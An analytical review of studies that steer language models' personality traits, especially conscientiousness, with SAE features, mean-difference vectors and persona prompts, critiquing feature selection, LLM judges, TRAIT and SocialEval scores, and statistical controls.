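The factor φᵢ is the largest value that the feature reached while the SAE was in training. Like the centroid unit, it sets the scale, so a strength of 1 adds the feature at the highest level recorded for ordinary text. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, the January paper by Zhang and colleagues, has the same formula and sample answers as the July paper, but gives the strengths as ±2.5 and ±5 where the July paper has ±0.5 and ±1. Unless the scaling changed, at least one set of labels is wrong, and the true strength is uncertain by a factor of five.

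According to the July account, each candidate was tested at seven strengths (0, ±0.25, ±0.5 and ±1). At each strength the model answered six open questions, one per facet. The question for order, for example, asks how the model would behave in a situation where minor details matter. Qwen read the seven answers to each question in order of strength and approved them if they were coherent and moved clearly from one end of the trait to the other, in either direction, since the sign of a feature is arbitrary. Because Qwen alone is too lenient, a psychologist then audited its verdicts and referred doubtful cases to a panel of three.

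A candidate needed to pass on only one of its six questions. If a useless feature had a 5% chance of getting through on any one question, its chance of getting through on at least one would be

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

The psychologist's audit should reduce that. But even a genuine pass may mean little, because a feature would qualify as a conscientiousness feature even if it affected only the answer about minor details and had no effect on promises or persistence.

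### A feature that is active on full stops

For conscientiousness, Zhang and colleagues selected feature 8233 in layer 7. It is active on 347 of the 500 high sentences and 31 of the 500 low ones, and the difference of 316 is far above the threshold. Any four of the six facets together supply only about 333 high sentences, so the feature must respond to at least five facets.

They also had Qwen rewrite every pair with different words and grammar but the same meaning. The feature was then active on 349 high-conscientiousness sentences and 20 low-conscientiousness ones, so it doesn't depend on a few giveaway words such as "meticulously".

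Feature 8233 is puzzling because, in most of the high sentences, it is active only on the full stop. Zhang and colleagues collected the tokens with the highest values, up to three from each high sentence. For the agreeableness feature, these tokens include "gently", "empathy" and "compassion", and for extraversion, "energy" and "enthusiasm". For feature 8233, these tokens include the full stop in 346 of 347 sentences. The reported percentages imply that the researchers collected only about 404 tokens in all for this feature, so it was active on a single token in at least 290 of the 347 sentences.

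They interpret the feature as a summary of the clause that has just ended. This is plausible because attention brings in only earlier tokens, so the full stop is the first point at which the model has the whole sentence. The feature can't simply be detecting full stops, since the low-conscientiousness sentences presumably end in them too and it does not activate on 469 of those sentences.

But if the feature sums up the clause, its position on the full stop doesn't indicate what it is summing up, whereas the agreeableness feature is active on words that suggest kindness. The high and low sentences also differ in more than conscientiousness. People in the high sentences are mostly coping well and doing things others would approve of, while many of those in the low sentences are letting someone down. A feature for "this person has the situation in hand" might therefore produce nearly the same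 counts. Rewriting the sentences would not reveal this, because the new sentences mean the same thing.

Zhang and colleagues could run a better test with data they already have. Their table gives each feature's counts only for its own trait, but they have 500 pairs for each of the other four traits and could count how often feature 8233 is active on sentences about kind or calm people. If it were also active on most of the calm sentences, "conscientiousness" would be the wrong name for it.

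The steering formula adds the same vector to h whatever the token is, which suggests that the researchers applied it at every token. If they did, the model received the signal in the middle of every sentence, whereas in the test sentences the signal appears almost only at the end. Steering this way might still make the model more careful, but it would not simply amplify something the model already does.

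### Detecting a trait without causing it

Feature 7508 in layer 23 separates the two sets of sentences even better than 8233 does.

| | Feature 8233 (layer 7) | Feature 7508 (layer 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Active on high sentences | 69.4% | 88.4% |
| Active on low sentences | 6.2% | 9.6% |
| Difference out of 500 | 316 | 394 |
| Effect of steering on answers | Clear enough to pass | Almost none |

Feature 7508's average value on the high-conscientiousness sentences is almost 14 times its average on the low ones, so anyone choosing a feature by these numbers would pick it. Yet when Zhang and colleagues steered with it and asked about behaviour in a complex situation, the answers they print for five steering strengths were nearly the same. In every one, the model said it would "remain calm and focused" and take a sensible approach. Steering upwards could have done nothing because the unsteered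 answer was already as conscientious as it could be, but that wouldn't explain why steering downwards at full strength didn't make the answer more careless.

The reason is that detecting and steering involve different parts of the model. Whether a feature is active on a sentence depends on the layers below it and on the SAE's encoder. What happens when a researcher adds the feature depends on the layers above. For a small push, the change in the scores for the next token is roughly

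Δz ≈ α φᵢ J dᵢ

where J is a table of numbers that describes how the later layers turn a small change in the activation into a change in those scores. If J dᵢ is close to zero, adding the feature does almost nothing, however well it sorts sentences. If J dᵢ is large, the push changes the output, though not necessarily in the direction of the trait. The counts N_high and N_low contain no information about J.

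Candidate features often fail to steer the model. Three psychologists reviewed 723 of them and accepted only 138 as having a valid steering effect. But a feature that separates high from low sentences well can also steer well. An extraversion feature in layer 14 is active on 93.4% of high-extraversion sentences and 25.8% of low-extraversion ones. It separates its sentences less sharply than feature 7508 does, but it moved the model's answers from "kind and respectful" to "full of energy and enthusiasm".

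Blas and colleagues found the same gap without using SAEs. They recorded activations for the statements themselves and for prompts that asked the model whether a statement described it and supplied the answer "Yes" or "No". Classifiers trained on the yes-or-no activations separated the two groups perfectly in every case, while those trained on the statement activations did so in only 0.6% of cases. But the statement activations were better for steering free answers. Their mean-difference vector had the strongest effect in 89.5% of comparisons, and no vector from the yes-or-no activations did so in more than 2.1%. Blas and colleagues think the classifiers had mostly learned to distinguish "Yes" from "No", which is easy to detect but not much use for making a model sound conscientious.

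A steering test shows only what a direction does on the task the researcher chose. Zhang and colleagues selected their conscientiousness feature using six questions about how the model would behave. The directions above come from similar material: statements about oneself, questionnaire answers, or replies in the role of a character. None comes from comparing a model's activations when it does a job carefully with those when it does the same job carelessly. The researchers would have discarded a feature that made the model recheck its sums but didn't change its answers to the six questions.

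## How are the effects measured?

Researchers can give a steered model a personality questionnaire, ask it for advice, have it describe its own behaviour, ask it questions about characters in a story, or give it a task to carry out. These tests are listed roughly from least to most behavioural.

### Self-report questionnaires

The Big Five Inventory (BFI) consists of 44 short descriptions, such as "Does a thorough job", and people rate how well each one fits them on a five-point scale. The IPIP-NEO covers all six facets of every trait, with 300 items in the full version and 120 in a common short form. "Keep my promises" and "Break rules" both measure dutifulness, and disagreeing with the second raises the score. To test a model, a researcher puts each statement and the scale into a prompt and records the model's rating.

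Models answer these questionnaires erratically. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) gave them to eight models, most of them small. They counted refusals and how often an answer changed when they reversed the answer options, used a different instruction or paraphrased the item. The last column is for TRAIT, their own test.

| Average over eight models | BFI | IPIP-NEO (300 items) | TRAIT |
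|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, free answer | 53.9% | 49.5% | 3.1% |
| Refusals, multiple choice | 30.8% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Answers that changed with option order | 62.0% | 62.3% | 33.5% |
| Answers that changed with the instruction | 37.2% | 44.5% | 31.6% |
| Answers that changed with a paraphrase | 22.9% | 24.5% | 24.5% |

If reversing the scale changes 62% of the answers, a small effect of steering will be hard to detect. A vector can also change the average score without changing any answer, by changing which items the model refuses. The eight models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well behave better. Models refuse far fewer items on TRAIT, but it is no more robust to paraphrase than the questionnaires.

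Like people, language models tend to shade their answers towards whatever sounds good. In 2024, Aadesh Salecha and colleagues varied how many Big Five items a model saw at once. Seeing more items made the personality test easier to recognise, and the models' answers moved towards the desirable end of each trait. GPT-4's answers moved by 1.2 human standard deviations. Reversing the wording of the items reduced the shift but did not remove it, so a tendency to agree with every item does not fully explain it. A later result is arguably a bigger problem for questionnaires. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Pengrui Han and others in which giving a model a persona changed its self-reports but only weakly changed its behaviour in concrete situations.

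Conscientiousness is a desirable trait, so a vector that only made the model give more socially desirable answers would raise its conscientiousness score. It would probably also raise the agreeableness score and lower the neuroticism score, so researchers can check for this by reporting all five traits whenever they steer one.

The questionnaires are also very likely in models' training data, since the IPIP items are in the public domain and available online with their scoring keys. In a test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly classified all 120 items in the short form as expressing a high or low level of their trait, without being shown any examples. This may reflect memory or ordinary comprehension, since an item like "Break rules" is easy to classify. Either way, the model can already identify the answers a conscientious person would give, and a questionnaire can't distinguish having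 the trait from imitating someone who does.

### Advice in everyday situations

TRAIT replaces statements about oneself with requests for advice. Lee and colleagues started from 71 questionnaire items, 44 from the BFI and 27 about narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They had GPT-4 expand these into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour, match each description to five everyday situations from a large database, and write a four-option question for each situation, giving 8,000 questions on eight traits.

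In one extraversion item, a user who goes for walks to clear their mind says that inviting friends has made the walks social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. Two options suit an extravert (keep up the social walks, or invite a new friend to a mindfulness class) and two suit an introvert (walk alone, or find a quiet hobby). Two psychology professionals tried to tell the high-trait options from the low-trait ones in a sample of 200 items and were right 97.5% of the time.

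Lee and colleagues score a model by the probability it gives each option's letter. Zhang and colleagues instead have the model write out its reasoning and then choose, which is closer to how people use a model. They score a trait as the share of valid answers in which the model picks a high-trait option.

A model that gives conscientious advice may not act conscientiously, just as a careless accountant can tell a client to keep every receipt. The chat-tuned models that Lee and colleagues tested also averaged 91 out of 100 on conscientiousness before any steering, which leaves far more room to steer downwards than upwards. Using only a few items per description also provides very little information. For extraversion, models split their answers two to three across the five situations for 53% of the descriptions.

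### Why a trait score needs a valid rate

The trait score excludes answers that are incoherent, break the instructions or contain no identifiable choice. A vector can therefore get a high score even if it makes most answers invalid. The valid rate is the share of answers included in the score.

When Zhang and colleagues used CAA to raise neuroticism, the trait score reached 0.929, but the valid rate fell to 0.141. One of the discarded answers repeated "I feel like I'm stuck in this situation" more than twenty times. (A judge looking only for signs of neuroticism might have given it full marks.) If s is the trait score and r is the valid rate, the share of all items on which the model leans towards the high option could be anywhere from

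rs to rs + (1 − r)

depending on how it would have answered the rest. Here that means anywhere from 13% to 99%. With a valid rate of 0.96 the range is only four percentage points wide, though that can still matter when the change in the score is equally small.

### Open answers and automatic judges

Researchers can also ask open-ended questions instead of multiple-choice ones. Zhang and colleagues used six open-ended questions, including the one about minor details, to select their conscientiousness feature. The model can't score well by recognising a good option, but its answers have to be graded, usually by another model.

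Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts of their judge, Qwen, with those of the three psychologists who reviewed 723 candidate features.

| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen accepted | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Qwen rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

Qwen found 75% of the valid features, but only 36% of the features it accepted were valid. It agreed with the psychologists on 70% of the candidates, whereas a judge who rejected every candidate would have agreed with them on 81%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, is about 0.31 between Qwen and the psychologists. Before the psychologists discussed the cases, their agreement with one another was 0.74 on a similar measure, and 0.63 for conscientiousness, their lowest figure.

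The 36% is low partly because few of the candidate features were valid. Qwen accepted 31% of the invalid candidates. With the same error rates, about 70% of the candidates it accepted would have been valid if half of all candidates were. Those error rates are acceptable for a first filter, which is how Zhang and colleagues used Qwen, but approval from such a judge would be poor evidence of a steering effect if a paper offered no other.

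Their prompt also listed the steering strength beside each answer, which gave Qwen a cue about where the change should appear. It would be easy to hide the strengths, shuffle the seven answers and ask the judge to put them in order. Random guessing would produce the correct order, either ascending or descending, once in 2,520 attempts on average.

Judges may also credit the wrong trait. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on TRAIT and tested it on the 120 IPIP-NEO items. It correctly identified whether an item showed a high or low level of a trait 94% of the time, but identified the trait itself only 65% of the time. GPT-4 got every level right but named the right trait for only 55% of items. A judge asked only about conscientiousness might therefore score an answer highly because it is kind or calm.

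Human readers can judge the effects instead, but this is expensive. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) spent $132,400 recruiting and training annotators for *Social Arena*, a benchmark of social intelligence. The annotators compare models' responses and write critiques of them.

### Stories with a correct answer

*SocialEval* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 2,493 multiple-choice questions about 32 abilities, including goal regulation, rule-following and responsibility management. The questions come from 153 branching stories, told mostly in dialogue and written by hired screenwriters. The test has an answer key, so it needs no judge to score the responses.

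One rule-following question comes from a retelling of *Journey to the West*, in which a monk and his disciples travel to fetch sacred scriptures. Two companions invite the disciple Little Sha to join their clique, and the question is how he should "express that he is following the master's rules". In the fitting answer, he declines because the master wouldn't want factions. In the others, he joins for their influence, promises to overlook the clique, or joins while claiming that the master values flexibility.

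The writers created the correct line to display an ability, based the question on that ability's definition, and added wrong options meant to be tempting. Trained inspectors then reviewed every story in up to three rounds, with an average agreement of 95%. Published examples have four options, so guessing should score about 25%. The realistic maximum is well below 100%. Graduate students averaged 79% on the English version overall and 73% on rule-following, where the best result was 78%. Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model that Zhang and colleagues steered, scored 52% on rule-following.

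The question states which quality the model should look for. Little Sha's question tests whether the model can pick out the line that sounds like obeying the master, not whether it would join the clique. That is closer to reading comprehension than to obedience. A high score on goal regulation evidently does not require good goals. In the goal regulation example, a schoolgirl in a zombie outbreak has gained enormous strength, and the answer that best shows planning is the one in which she resolves to eliminate a rival and take over the camp.

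SocialEval's second task is closer to a test of behaviour. The model plays the main character, knows what the character wants, and picks a line at each branching point, of which there are 5.5 on average, until the story ends in success or failure. In English, humans reached the goal 55% of the time and the best model 46%. Chen and colleagues found that models tend to choose pleasant behaviour even when it makes them fail, a habit that a stronger commitment to goals ought to change. Zhang and colleagues used only SocialEval's ability questions, not this task.

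Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model's choices match what it would write unprompted. They had Llama-3.1-8B write the character's next line in English, and 56% of its lines resembled one of the available options. In those cases, the model had chosen the matching option 74% of the time. Random choice would match roughly half the time, since there are only about two options at each point. Larger models had chosen the matching option about 85% of the time.

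Zhang and colleagues don't report how many SocialEval answers were valid, but some seem to be missing from their results. For ethical competence, the unsteered accuracy of 0.4648 is 33 out of 71. The accuracy after steering towards conscientiousness, 0.6154, doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 71, and the closest fit is 40 out of 65. If six answers were dropped as invalid and all six would have been wrong, the accuracy over all 71 questions would be 56% instead of 62%.

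### Skills and traits

The 32 abilities come from the Behavioral, Emotional, and Social Skills Inventory (BESSI), which Christopher Soto and colleagues published in 2022. It measures skills, which are what people can do when the situation calls for it, rather than traits, which are what they tend to do. For example, someone who is able to keep perfect accounts may not usually do so.

Steering is meant to change a model's tendencies, which a SocialEval score may not capture. If a model can already recognise the rule-abiding option but often ignores rules when it works, a vector that corrected this habit would be a success but might not raise the score. A vector that made the model read more attentively would raise the score without making the model more dutiful. The distinction between ability and tendency is especially sharp in language models, because the same model can write as a careful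 person or a careless one on request.

SocialEval takes only the names and definitions from BESSI and uses a different method of measurement. People filling in BESSI rate how well they can do things. SocialEval defines rule-following as conduct, "Adhering to established rules, norms, and guidelines", and measures it by asking which line expresses it. Findings about conscientious people therefore don't translate directly into predictions about SocialEval scores.

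### Work to do

The most direct test is to give the model a task. For example, it could receive fifty invoices, the suppliers' contracts and a payment tool, with instructions to ask before paying any large sum. Three invoices are duplicates, and one supplier's name doesn't match its contract. The researcher then checks the record to see which invoices the model paid, which contracts it opened and whether it asked for approval.

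A task in which the model must finish a batch of work and ask for approval can separate parts of conscientiousness that questionnaires combine. Finishing the batch shows persistence, and asking for approval shows rule-following. A tight deadline would show which one the model drops when it can't do both.

The main difficulty is that a model can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the trait. A small model may pay an invoice twice because it lost track of the list, and making it more dutiful will not fix that. The researcher needs a task that the unsteered model can usually complete, and must run it many times because random sampling alone will make the results vary.

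### Controls

If a steered model scores higher on rule-following, the vector may have made it more conscientious, but there are other explanations. A convincing study needs these controls to rule them out:

- **A random vector of the same length.** Almost any large push changes some answers. If a trait vector has a bigger effect than each of twenty random ones, the probability of that happening by luck is about 1 in 21. Random directions may be too easy to beat, because the model may make little use of them, so randomly chosen SAE features would be a fairer comparison. The July paper by Zhang and colleagues includes neither.
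- **Both signs.** Adding and subtracting the vector should move the score in opposite directions. If both lower it, the vector is probably just doing damage.
- **Several strengths.** A gradual change is more convincing than a jump at one setting, and it also shows where the answers begin to break down. On TRAIT and SocialEval, Zhang and colleagues report only −1, 0 and +1.
- **A persona prompt.** Steering is of little practical use if a sentence of instruction works as well. The prompt should get as much care as the vector, though. Zhang and colleagues picked their features after testing many candidates and compared them on TRAIT with one published prompting method.
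- **Held-out tasks.** A vector chosen because it changes certain answers will naturally change those answers. Zhang and colleagues meet this requirement, since neither TRAIT nor SocialEval played a part in the selection.
- **Tests of general ability.** Arithmetic or plain reading comprehension would show whether the vector simply makes the model better or worse at tests. This is especially important for SocialEval, which depends so much on reading.
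- **A correction for many comparisons.** With 32 abilities and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 81% if the tests are independent. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 32, which gives 0.16%. Naming the three relevant abilities in advance is less costly, because the threshold is then 1.7%. Zhang and colleagues print results for 11 of the 32 abilities under conscientiousness steering, without significance tests.

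## Does steering change how conscientious a model appears on personality tests?

Steering raised and lowered conscientiousness as intended on TRAIT, the multiple-choice test of everyday advice, but only by a few points. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B picked a conscientious option in 87.0% of its valid answers without steering. Adding feature 8233 raised this to 90.4%, and subtracting it lowered it to 82.9%. They also tested CAA and P² (Personality Prompting), a published persona prompt that describes someone high or low in the trait. The table gives the trait scores.

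| Trait | No steering | SAE feature, up / down | Persona prompt, up / down | CAA, up / down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .870 | .904 / .829 | .861 / .822 | .715 / .763 |
| Agreeableness | .705 | .785 / .628 | .758 / .610 | .807 / .422 |
| Extraversion | .446 | .661 / .397 | .572 / .215 | .295 / .143 |
| Neuroticism | .212 | .441 / .102 | .221 / .126 | .929 / .127 |
| Openness | .521 | .544 / .516 | .616 / .403 | .614 / .352 |

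TRAIT has 1,000 questions for each trait, so the conscientiousness scores can be converted into numbers of answers. Without steering, the model gave 833 conscientious answers, 125 careless ones and 42 invalid ones. Steering up changed this to 869, 92 and 39, and steering down to 817, 168 and 15. Even if all the invalid answers had been careless under steering up and conscientious under steering down, steering up would still have produced 37 more conscientious answers. The gain over the unsteered model is less certain, because the same worst-case assumption would put the unsteered model slightly ahead, with 875 conscientious answers to 869.

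The gap in conscientiousness scores between steering up and steering down is unlikely to be due to chance. If the questions were independent, the gap would be almost five standard errors wide (a standard error is the typical size of a chance difference). They aren't fully independent, because TRAIT has five questions for each description of behaviour, so the real margin is somewhat smaller. Zhang and colleagues report the expected order of scores for all five traits, but the same calculation for openness gives a gap of only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

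CAA lowered the conscientiousness score when steering in either direction, and lowered it more when the aim was to raise it. The share of valid answers also fell, to 93.0% and 80.0%, which suggests that the vector mostly degraded the model's output. The untuned strength and layer may be to blame, but CAA was equally untuned for agreeableness and openness, where it moved scores further than the SAE features did and at least 93% of answers stayed valid. Using an early layer can't be the whole problem either, since CAA worked for openness at layer 6 and failed for conscientiousness at layer 7.

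The persona prompt had almost no effect when it described a conscientious person. The trait score fell slightly, although more of the answers were valid. Conscientious answers rose from 833 to 848, and careless answers rose from 125 to 137.

### Little room at the top

Steering the model towards each trait raised its conscientiousness score by 3 points and its extraversion score by 21. Much of this difference comes from the starting scores. Conscientiousness started at 87%, so it could rise by at most 13 points, and the remaining questions are presumably those on which the model most strongly favours the careless option.

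Odds allow a fairer comparison than points. If p is the share of high-trait answers, the odds are p / (1 − p). Steering raised the odds of a conscientious answer from 6.7 to 9.4, a factor of 1.4, and the odds of an extraverted answer from 0.8 to 1.9, a factor of 2.4. If the conscientiousness feature had also multiplied the odds by 2.4, the score would have reached about 94%, a gain of 7 points. The ceiling therefore accounts for most of the difference between the two traits, but the conscientiousness feature also had a weaker effect on the odds.

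This limit does not apply when the feature is subtracted. The conscientiousness score could have fallen by 87 points but fell by 4. Subtracting the extraversion feature had about as weak an effect (5 points), although prompting the same model with an introvert persona lowered its score from 45% to 21%. The model could clearly give introverted advice, but subtracting the feature did not elicit it.

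### Open answers from fourteen models

Free answers leave more room to measure an effect. Blas and colleagues asked 14 models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, what they would do in short everyday situations. Each answer began "I would" and ran to at most 64 tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rated it from 1 to 5 for the trait. They summed up each method on each model in one number:

Φ = average over the five traits of (score when steered up + 6 − score when steered down)

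The maximum Φ is 10. A method that does nothing gets 6, because the scores after steering up and steering down are then equal and cancel. Φ − 6 is therefore the average gap between the two scores.

The mean-difference vectors beat P² in 11 of the 14 models, with a Φ between 3.6% and 16.4% higher. These percentages understate the advantage because Φ includes six points that every method gets regardless of its effect. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had a Φ of 9.1 with steering and 8.7 with P², a difference of under 5%, but the gap between its test scores when the trait was pushed up and when it was pushed down was about 15% wider with steering (3.1 points compared with 2.7). The three exceptions were all versions of Google's Gemma 3, and steering barely worked on the smallest of them.

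Using the prompt and the vector together beat either one alone in 13 models. Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.1 with the prompt, 9.2 with the vector and 9.6 with both.

For conscientiousness, the best settings gave an average score of 4.9 when steering up and about 1.6 when steering down, across the 13 models other than the smallest Gemma. The weakest results were 4.5 and 2.5, so all 13 models moved a long way. But these scores come from the small classifier that Blas and colleagues used to choose their settings. They trained it on the same statements that produced the vectors, so it is biased towards answers that sound like those statements. Blas and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which is why they had GPT-5.1 score the comparison with P².

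They give a fuller breakdown for Qwen3-1.7B. The questionnaire is a version of the 120-item IPIP-NEO, and the classifier again scores the open answers.

| Conscientiousness in Qwen3-1.7B (1 to 5) | Questionnaire, up / down | Open answers, up / down |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.9–4.0 | 3.7 |
| Persona prompt | 3.5 / 3.3 | 4.7 / 3.6 |
| Mean-difference vector | 4.9 / 2.8 | 5.0 / 1.4 |

As on TRAIT, the prompt describing a conscientious person did not raise the multiple-choice score, and here it lowered the score by almost half a point. In this model's open answers, the same prompt worked nearly as well as the vector for raising conscientiousness, which is what most developers would want to do. Steering was much better than prompting only at lowering conscientiousness. The vector brought the score down to 1.4, while the P² prompt describing a person who lacks self-control and gives no thought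 to the future left the model's answers about as conscientious as with no prompt.

The comparison between steering and P² isn't quite even, because each method had an advantage. Blas and colleagues tried the steering vector at every layer and at many strengths, apparently using the same kind of questions as in the final comparison, while P² had one fixed wording per trait and direction. But the definition of conscientiousness they gave the judge, GPT-5.1, lists the same six facets as the P² prompt, almost word for word, so a model that echoed its prompt would have used the same words as the judge's definition.

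### A vector against a description

The extraversion vector that Frising and Balcells tested, by contrast, worked on a forced-choice test but hardly at all in open text. Llama 3.3 70B was given five extraverted and five introverted statements and had to choose the five that described it best. As the steering strength rose, its choices switched in steps at uneven intervals. This was a fairly easy test, because half of the statements came from the questionnaire used to build the vector.

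They judged the open answers by reading them, without scoring them. The effect may have been weak because they added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, not during the answer. Blas and colleagues added theirs throughout the answer. When they added it at only every second token, the effect was smaller, and at every third or fourth token it was smaller still.

The vector also lost its effect on the forced choice when the prompt described a character, but that character was an extravert. There was probably nothing left to gain when Frising and Balcells steered up, and the description overrode the vector when they steered down. This is consistent with the success of combining prompt and vector in the 14 models, where the two always pushed the same way. A company that deploys a model usually writes a system prompt, and a prompt that describes a breezy, spontaneous assistant might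 undo a conscientiousness vector. A stronger vector, added at every token, might override the prompt, but neither group tested this.

### Fine-tuning and the cost to general ability

Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, compared steering with prompting and with fine-tuning. Each prompt gave worked examples of all five traits, then asked for one of them. They used a classifier to measure how far each method raised the trait, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tested the models on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in many subjects, and GAIA, a set of practical tasks for AI assistants. The table shows how Gemma-2-2B's scores changed when the target was conscientiousness. It was the only model they steered.

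| Method | Change in trait | Change in MMLU accuracy | Change in GAIA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | +0.81 | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Fine-tuning | +0.78 | +0.01 | −0.06 |
| Steering | +0.29 | −0.43 | −0.04 |

Steering changed the trait least and lowered the model's MMLU score by far the most, by 43 percentage points. Lost knowledge is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Guessing scores 25%, so the steered model did worse than guessing unless the unsteered model had scored above 68%, which would be surprising for a model this small. The steered model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Steering also shifted the model 22 points towards stereotyped answers on BBQ, a test of social bias, whereas prompting shifted it about one point the other way.

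Handa and colleagues say that fine-tuning harms performance more than steering does, but in their Gemma results it lowered MMLU accuracy more than steering only for openness (9 points versus 3). In Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning raised conscientiousness by 0.84 and prompting by 0.83, and neither changed MMLU accuracy by more than 4 points.

Steering some traits harms performance much more than steering others. Extraversion rose by 0.64 with a loss of 14 points on MMLU, a much smaller loss relative to the gain than for conscientiousness. This suggests that the strength or the layer was badly wrong for conscientiousness in particular. A large loss is a reason to look for better settings before concluding that the trait can't be steered without one.

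Steering too strongly can damage an answer well before the answer becomes gibberish. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including the Big Five, at strengths from 1 to 20. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the target behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question. As the strength rose, the behaviour score climbed to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

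On the Big Five traits, steering averaged 90.8 for the target behaviour, slightly higher than the 87.9 for a persona prompt. Across all 50 behaviours, however, steered answers averaged 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, while prompted answers scored at least 78 for relevance and about 88 for coherence. An answer can sound conscientious without addressing the question. The low averages may include steering strengths that nobody would use in practice, so they probably overstate how much careful steering reduces relevance and coherence. Bas and Novak also write that personality traits peaked lower than stock characters such as pirates, which is hard to reconcile with category averages of 90.8 for the traits and 67.1 for the characters.

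Blas and colleagues did not see such a peak. In 96% of their tests, the score for the steered trait rose or fell in a roughly straight line with the steering strength. The two results are compatible, because they measured only up to the best strength that still gave fluent answers, which is the rising side of the curve. They checked for fluency, but a fluent answer can still be wrong. They did not test how the vectors affected other abilities, and Zhang and colleagues' valid rates do not measure this either.

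### Why studies disagree about prompting

In 2025 Amin Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that P², a prompting method, steered personality better than mean-difference vectors did. Xiachong Feng and colleagues used a similar method and found the reverse. Blas and colleagues, who describe both results, also found that vectors worked better. Two of the three had worked on the Banayeeanzade study, and their vectors largely follow its method, so the different result must come mostly from how they used the vectors.

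Blas and colleagues credit their wider search for the right steering strength, measured in centroid units. In Qwen3-1.7B, the best strength for raising conscientiousness in open answers was 9 units, far higher than most people would think to try. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because they also left the model's instructions unaltered and added the vector only while the model was answering, and they did not test these changes separately.

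The choice of layer also matters, because a vector that looks weak at one layer may work better at a neighbouring one. The best layer for raising conscientiousness in Qwen3-1.7B was layer 14 for open answers and layer 17 for the questionnaire. Bas and Novak steered at layer 15 throughout, and Handa and colleagues collected activations from layers 5, 10, 15 and 20.

Changing the test can change which vector looks best. Blas and colleagues' preferred vector won almost 90% of comparisons on open answers, but won or tied in only 47% on the questionnaire. Vectors that had hardly worked in open text won or tied in up to 29% of the questionnaire comparisons. A questionnaire answer is a single letter, so anything that changes how likely the model is to pick "A" rather than "E" changes the score. This may partly explain why Frising and Balcells found a strong effect on forced-choice questions and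 a weak one in open text.

Prompts also vary in how much they change conscientiousness. P² barely moved it on TRAIT, while Handa and colleagues' prompt with examples raised it by 0.81 on their scale. If Blas and colleagues had used a prompt like that, steering might have outperformed prompting in fewer than 11 models. For now, a well-tuned vector seems to work better than a fixed personality description in short open answers, especially for making a model less conscientious. If the vector is poorly tuned, a prompt with good examples works better and takes far fewer resources.

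### One question at a time

All of these scores are averages over many questions, so they can rise while some of the answers get worse. The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measures how often this happens by applying CAA to Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's personality, ethics, politics and other tendencies. One question asks whether the model would take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week.

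For each question, Braun compared the model's raw scores for the two answers:

m = score of the answer that fits the behaviour − score of the other answer

Steering reduced m, making the intended answer less likely, on about a third of all questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across question sets. Even in the six sets that responded best, where steering multiplied the odds of the intended answer by between 8 and 23 on average, it reduced m on roughly 10% to 20% of questions.

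Braun wrote the training prompts in seven ways, some with instructions and some with examples. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, but none was clearly more reliable than the others, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same sets. This suggests that the unreliability comes from how the model represents some behaviours rather than how researchers collect the examples.

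Two measurements on the training examples helped to predict which behaviours would respond reliably. One was whether the differences between paired examples all pointed roughly the same way. The other was how well the two groups separated along the steering direction, relative to their spread:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two groups along that direction, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. Bas and Novak found no relation between the gap in their training examples and how well steering worked (a correlation of −.05 over 50 behaviours). This is less of a conflict than it seems, because they did not divide the gap by the spread, and two groups whose averages are far apart can still overlap.

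Conscientiousness may well be one of the harder traits to steer. Keeping a promise, tidying a desk and thinking before acting all count towards it, and if a model represents them in different directions, their average may not fit any of them well. A conscientiousness vector might then make the model more careful about deadlines but less careful about details. Researchers could check for this by reporting how many answers become conscientious and how many stop being so. Zhang and colleagues' 36 additional conscientious answers on TRAIT could mean that 36 answers became conscientious and none changed the other way, or that 136 became conscientious and 100 stopped being so. The published scores fit both possibilities, but a developer would have good reason to avoid a vector that made 100 answers less conscientious.

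## Does steering improve answers on goal, rule and responsibility tasks?

The evidence that steering improves answers is weak. When Zhang and colleagues steered their model towards conscientiousness, its score on SocialEval's responsibility questions rose from 57% to 62%, or two more correct answers. Their tables include no conscientiousness scores for goal regulation or rule-following. Steering away from the trait made the answers worse, and this effect was clearer.

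### The scores

The experiment used feature 8233 at strengths of −1, 0 and +1. At each strength the model answered SocialEval's multiple-choice questions, most of which ask which line in a story shows a named ability. The tables in both papers list 11 of the 32 abilities for conscientiousness. These four changed most between −1 and +1:

| Ability | −1 | 0 | +1 | Change when lowered | Change when raised |
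|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility management | .446 | .571 | .618 | −.125 | +.047 |
| Ethical competence | .439 | .465 | .615 | −.025 | +.151 |
| Teamwork | .435 | .611 | .632 | −.176 | +.021 |
| Stress regulation | .472 | .614 | .615 | −.142 | +.001 |

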